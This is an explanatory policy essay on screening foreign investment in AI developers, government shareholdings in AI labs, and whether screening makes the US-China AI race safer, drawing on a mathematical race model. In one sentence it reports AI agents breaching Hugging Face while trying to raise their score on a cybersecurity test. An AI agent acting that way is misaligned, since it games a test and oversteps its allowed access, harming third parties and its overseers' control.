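A government could use reviews to demand more than it does now. Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund wants to invest in Larkspur, the fictional Californian developer. CFIUS would have the power to bar the fund from discussing release dates with Larkspur's managers, because that condition addresses influence the investment might create. CFIUS would find it much harder to justify requiring outside experts to test whether each Larkspur model could help with biological weapons, since that danger doesn't come from the fund.

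CFIUS could argue that the two are connected. Money from Abu Dhabi might let Larkspur train a more dangerous model, or the fund might later press the company to release it. The U.S. Steel agreement shows how broadly officials can interpret national security. But the more broadly they interpret it, the easier it becomes for an administration to demand things that have little to do with security or safety.

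Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An administration that disliked those limits could use an investment review to press Anthropic to remove them. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the safety conditions that CFIUS may impose, but companies would have trouble enforcing the list in court because American judges can't review the president's findings on a foreign investment.

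The developer also has to value the investment enough to accept the conditions. Suppose the fund offers Larkspur $1 billion, and the next-best investor would pay 3 percent less for the same shares. The fund's offer is worth about $30 million more to Larkspur's owners, so they should reject any conditions that would cost them more than that. Large developers would reach such a limit quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures, so a delay that lost it 1 percent of one month's sales would cost about $56 million.

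Officials would then have to check that the developer complied. They faced a similar problem with TikTok. In 2022 its Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered CFIUS an agreement under which the American company Oracle would inspect the app's source code and the government could order a shutdown. The government rejected the offer, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor compliance. It later told a court that Oracle would need three years to review the roughly two billion lines of code. Testing a frontier model is a different task, but it also requires specialists, computing capacity and access to unpublished systems. CFIUS could hire specialists or rely on government institutes that already test models, so a testing condition would be more practical than it seems given CFIUS's present staff.

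Even if the conditions worked, secrecy would limit their benefit. Rival developers couldn't learn from them, and the public couldn't tell whether Larkspur had kept its promises. CFIUS needs to protect trade secrets and intelligence, but it could publish a short notice of each safety condition without revealing either, much as the British government does with its final orders.

Even with better reviews, CFIUS would have no authority over a developer financed entirely by Americans. If Larkspur had to pay for outside testing and an American-funded competitor did not, Larkspur would have a reason to refuse Abu Dhabi's money and avoid the tests. The conditions would also lapse when the fund sold its shares, although the models would be no less dangerous. Supporters can reasonably say that covering some developers is better than covering none, especially if Congress won't pass a general law. Screening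 would make sense as a temporary way to control access to weights, where the foreign investor may add to the risk. For testing and release decisions, a rule based on what a model can do would cover the same danger regardless of who paid for the model.

### The government as a shareholder

In June 2026 American officials began publicly discussing government ownership of part of the leading AI companies, which would be another source of influence over them. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that President Trump confirmed the talks and that OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year. Under one version, companies would donate shares to a fund that would pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

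In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake. Deutscher calculated that this would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time, and the same share of Anthropic $48.25 billion. Anthropic's share would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought in its public offering. The government has already taken stakes in Intel and in quantum computing companies including IBM. But Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reports that no legal mechanism exists for the AI plan, and Congress may have to create one.

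An ordinary 5 percent stake would give the government money but almost no control over safety. At OpenAI the charity appoints the whole board, and at Anthropic the trust and the founders can outvote everyone else. To gain that control, the government would need special rights, such as its own director or a veto over releases. Deutscher says it is unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for the kind of veto they have at U.S. Steel.

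Ownership could also make the government a more lenient regulator. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the question of regulatory conflicts, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. If households received dividends from OpenAI, an official who delayed its next model could anger voters as well as the company. Some of this conflict already exists, because the federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim than a 5 percent stake. But a falling share price is more visible than a fall in future tax receipts, and a fund holding only a few AI companies would depend heavily on each of them.

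Porcaro describes a more forceful possibility. The American government can take private property if it pays fair compensation. In an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, it could get control by taking 51 percent of them for $102 million. At Anthropic it could try to take only the trust's share and the founders' share, which together control the company but carry no claim on its profits. A court might set the compensation far below the company's market value.

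He presents this as a hypothetical and thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. Shareholders would sue, a court might reject the maneuver, and engineers could leave. A president acting without Congress would also face the precedent of 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Anthropic gave control to two shares partly to keep investors from pushing it toward quick profits, but that design could also make a government takeover cheaper. Officials who took control could delay a dangerous model, but they could also order Anthropic to release one or remove its limits on military use.

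## Whether screening makes the AI race safer or more dangerous

Screening might make AI safer without changing any developer's testing or governance. If it slows a rival country, the leading country's developers have more time to be careful before anyone overtakes them. People who want to deny a rival money, chips or technology for this reason often worry about racing too. When ChinaTalk asked Dario Amodei how he reconciled the two, he said they "aren't really opposed". He worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched.

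### The case for denial

Investment screening makes the AI race safer only if it slows the rival, the leader spends the extra time on safety, and the leader's domestic competitors don't use up the lead.

Investment controls have done little to slow Chinese developers, who replaced American money with Chinese money and remain a few months behind. Even supporters of denial consider hardware more important than investment. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Any extra time the United States has gained probably came mostly from chip controls.

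Some evidence suggests that leading developers will slow down for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI paused model training after AI agents breached the company Hugging Face while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to an incident, and nothing public suggests that either company slowed down because its lead over China had grown. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

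The effect of screening on safety depends largely on how long safety work takes. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. If that estimate is right, American developers can already be careful without losing their lead, whereas if Lifland is right, no investment rule will give them enough time. Tighter investment controls would therefore matter only if the leader needed slightly more time than it already had.

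American developers also race one another, and controls on Chinese investment don't address that race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. If Anthropic uses a three-month lead over China for testing and OpenAI does not, Anthropic could fall behind OpenAI long before a Chinese developer catches up. A rule requiring the same precautions of every American developer would protect time for testing better than another restriction on investors.

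Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that fears permanent defeat might tell its developers to skip precautions, which could cancel the benefit of slowing them through investment screening.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

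A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e is how bad the team thinks a rival's win would be. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To catch up, the follower would have to choose a safety level Δ below the leader's, so its AI would succeed with probability s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff from catching up. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

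s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the follower to overtake it. That level is s = Δ / e, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e. The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
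| Controls slow the follower | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Controls slow the follower and raise enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls only raise enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. In this example they increase the lead by a third, so they reduce the risk if enmity stays below about 0.67.

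A competitor at home changes the result. If a second American team is only 0.05 behind the leader and enmity is 0.5 between every pair of teams, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 however far behind the Chinese team is. American companies may mind one another's success less than China's. With an enmity of 0.1 between them, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5. The original paper gives every pair the same enmity but mentions different levels as a possible refinement.

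The percentages are not estimates for real companies. The model has a single finish line, and it leaves out harm from people who misuse an AI that works as intended. It also assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety, which is one of the things supporters of denial have to prove.

### How screening changes the variables

Adding teams usually increases the risk in the model. If all teams know each other's capabilities, μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from about 83 percent with two teams to 87.5 percent with three. Screening could reduce the number of teams by cutting off a new laboratory's funding, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all found other investors.

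Screening can also keep the number of teams high. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce that number, and governments use screening to block cross-border mergers. After China made Meta give up Manus, Meta put more effort into its own agents, so two groups were working separately where there might have been one.

The same authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and forming joint projects. Investment bans make all of these harder between American and Chinese developers. The bans also reduce the number of people in each country who would lose money if the other country's developers failed. Some companies have added their own ownership tests. Chhabra reports that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region.

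Nobody has measured how much separate ownership adds to enmity. The military rivalry, the dispute over Taiwan and the chip controls probably matter far more than whether a Californian fund owns 5 percent of Moonshot. Screening probably has even less effect on how much a team can gain by skimping on safety, which depends mostly on the technology.

### Letting rivals own part of the winner

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes something close to the opposite of screening. Under a host government's rules, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People and governments around the world, including governments the host considers rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. A rival that expects part of the profits and some say in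 decisions would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project.

Voting power could be partly separate from ownership. In Bostrom's example, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes may be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Screening directly limits this plan. The full version would require the American government to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell, as it forced Jupiter's Chinese owner and the Saudi fund invested in Rain to do. Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that the existing situation already roughly resembled his proposal. Excluding Chinese buyers from the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings a year later was a step away from that proposal, although both companies' shares now trade on an exchange.

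How much a stake in the leader would reduce a rival's enmity depends on why the rival minds losing. Suppose the follower in the two-team example, with an enmity of 0.5, gets a 20 percent stake in the leader. If it minds only the lost profit, the stake offsets a fifth of its loss, so enmity falls to 0.4 and the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If lost profit accounts for only a quarter of the follower's enmity and fear of the leader's power for the rest, enmity falls only to 0.475 and safety rises to about 0.63.

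A government is probably closer to the second case. Dividends don't protect a country from a rival's new weapons, and the host might refuse to sell it the best AI. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it owned a large share of an American developer and trusted the American government to respect its ownership. He expects the stake to make those projects slightly less urgent or slightly smaller. The stake might matter more if racing became so plainly dangerous that even rival powers wanted a reason to stop.

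The host government might also seize the shares. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter argued that no foreign government could rely on an American guarantee after President Trump's conduct. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy large amounts of American assets, so confidence in American property law may have survived better than confidence in other promises. But most foreign investors don't expect a conflict with the United States. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Chinese officials would have to expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan.

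Bostrom suggests safeguards against seizure. The company could spread its data centers and model weights over several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys that would let them shut down its American data centers if enough of them acted together. The US government would be unlikely to give foreign governments that power, and keeping copies of the weights in more places would make them easier to steal.

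Shareholders may have little control anyway. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote even a very large Chinese holding.

Beijing would also have to cooperate. In late May 2026, it announced a crackdown on cross-border investment and said it would punish three online brokers for illegally moving money abroad, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). *Open global investment comparisons and critique* points out that China also restricts foreign investment and heavily controls its companies, so foreigners would have even less reason to trust a Chinese version of the plan.

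Open investment could speed up the race by giving the company more cash. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that governments buy only existing shares, which would avoid this problem but provide no money to a developer that needs capital.

### Common ownership and competition

Economists still dispute whether companies compete less when they have the same shareholders. An investor with shares in two airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other by cutting fares. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership had raised American airfares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the evidence and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares.

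Weaker competition raises air fares, but in AI it could be useful if it gave developers more time to test their models. Amazon and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX also owns parts of both, along with a stake that began as an investment in xAI. But Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to the two developers, so they earn more when both train larger models sooner. There is no public evidence that any of these investors has asked a developer to slow down.

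Common ownership between American and Chinese developers is mostly limited to listed shares, which American index funds may still buy. Bostrom cites an estimate that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American listed companies. Their influence over a Chinese developer would be much smaller. An American investor with a board seat and a large private stake in a Chinese developer might be able to argue for a slower release, but the outbound rule restricts that kind of investment most.

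### Who has reacted to whom

If screening raises enmity, we would expect governments to respond to each other's restrictions with new ones. Governments imposed many restrictions from 2023 to 2026, but few were clearly retaliation.

| Action | What followed | Evidence of a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden orders outbound controls, August 2023; rule takes effect, January 2025 | China puts outbound regulations on its 2025 legislative agenda | Sequence only |
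| Dutch government takes control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, late 2025 | China restricts exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan | Retaliation |
| Meta buys Manus, December 2025 | China cancels the sale, April 2026 | Response to the sale, with no stated link to American screening |
| China cancels the Manus sale, April 27, 2026 | Premier signs the outbound regulations, May 5 | Cabinet had already approved them |
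| US Treasury proposes a stricter outbound rule, October 22, 2026 | China protests two days later | Stated response, with no countermeasure announced |

RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, describes China's export restrictions as a response to the Dutch seizure of Nexperia. This is good evidence that Beijing will respond when a government takes over a Chinese-owned company. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to AI screening, because Nexperia makes ordinary chips and the Dutch government used an emergency law on essential goods.

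The dates are less helpful for China's outbound regulations. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) reports that the State Council approved them on April 17, ten days before the Manus order. The sale to Meta came before both, but Geopolitechs notes that neither the regulations nor the official explanations mention any particular case. The state-owned China Daily (2026) called the regulations a "timely response" to the difficulties of Chinese companies abroad. Its example, a Panamanian court's decision to annul a Hong Kong company's contract for two ports, did not involve AI.

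The regulations nevertheless make retaliation easier. If Chinese investors face barriers in a foreign country, the Ministry of Commerce can investigate, and the government can then restrict trade in goods, technology or services with that country. According to the Financial Express, Beijing could block an unrelated acquisition by an American company if Washington put a Chinese technology company on a sanctions list. Han Shen Lin of the consultancy The Asia Group told Reuters that the rules codify "a full retaliatory toolkit" against Americans who take part in investment screening. Two decrees from April 2026 also allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions. China is not publicly known to have used any of these powers over an AI investment.

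China's Ministry of Commerce expressed "grave concern" about the U.S. Treasury's October proposal, said that the proposal ran counter to a consensus between the two countries' leaders, and warned that it reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026).

American restrictions don't seem to be retaliation for Chinese screening either. Rhodium Group credits the House of Representatives' select committee on China with driving the COINS Act. The proposed tests for which companies count as Chinese are a response to Manus, but they address the company's move to Singapore, which Beijing also disliked.

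Rhodium Group expects Washington to press allies to adopt similar rules, but that is still only a forecast. The European Commission issued its recommendation on outbound investment two weeks after the American rule took effect, but it had published a white paper on the subject a year earlier, so the timing alone is little evidence of imitation or pressure. Allies that adopt similar rules would risk Chinese countermeasures, and the Nexperia case shows how quickly those can disrupt a European company.

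### What governments stop seeing

An investor with a board seat can learn how much computing power a developer has, what it plans to train and how its models did in testing. The investor's government can ask for some of this information or require it in a filing. A flat ban on American investment in Chinese AI would end these reports. Chinese law makes the lost information harder to get in other ways, because people in China who give evidence to foreign investigators must comply with laws on state secrets, data and technology exports, and sometimes need official approval.

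A government that knows little about a rival's capabilities may overestimate them. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and this helped justify building more American ones. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Officials who don't know how far behind Chinese developers are could similarly push American developers to hurry.

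In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Real developers know a good deal about themselves, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The model uses μ for how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and enmity for how hostile the teams are to each other. With two teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, secrecy is safer, and the average chance of disaster is about 33 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public. If μ is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more and the teams are less hostile, openness is safer, and the chance is about 73 percent if capabilities are public and 82 percent if they are private.

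Governments probably lose little information about finished models when investment stops. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American officials can test the models themselves. They can't test a model still in training, or see whether its developer ignored a warning from its safety staff. An investor with a board seat might know about both, but most American investors in Chinese developers never had that much access.

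### Trading the controls away

The president can't repeal the COINS Act alone, but the Treasury could soften the October proposal as part of a deal. The Chinese ministry's complaint that the proposal violates the leaders' consensus suggests that Beijing sees investment controls as open to negotiation. But Rhodium Group reads the proposal as a sign that competition with China limits what Trump is willing to trade away.

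Relaxing investment controls would also be a modest concession. Chinese developers already have more willing investors than they need, so access to American money is worth much less to them than access to the best American chips. The two governments have already restricted exports of chips and rare-earth minerals to each other, according to Wiseman and Tang, so negotiators have more valuable concessions to offer.

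Permission to invest has one advantage over chips in a negotiation. If China broke an agreement to slow AI development, Washington could forbid new investments the next day, but it couldn't recall processors already running in Chinese data centers. American investors would still have trouble withdrawing money they had already put into private Chinese companies.

Lifland would use denial mainly as a fallback. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down. Bostrom suggests offering shares with extra votes to countries that help restrict chip exports or join a framework for responsible AI. Under both plans, each government would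 need to check that the other was keeping its promises. Investors on the boards of the other country's developers could supply some of the information, but neither government would probably rely on them without its own inspectors.
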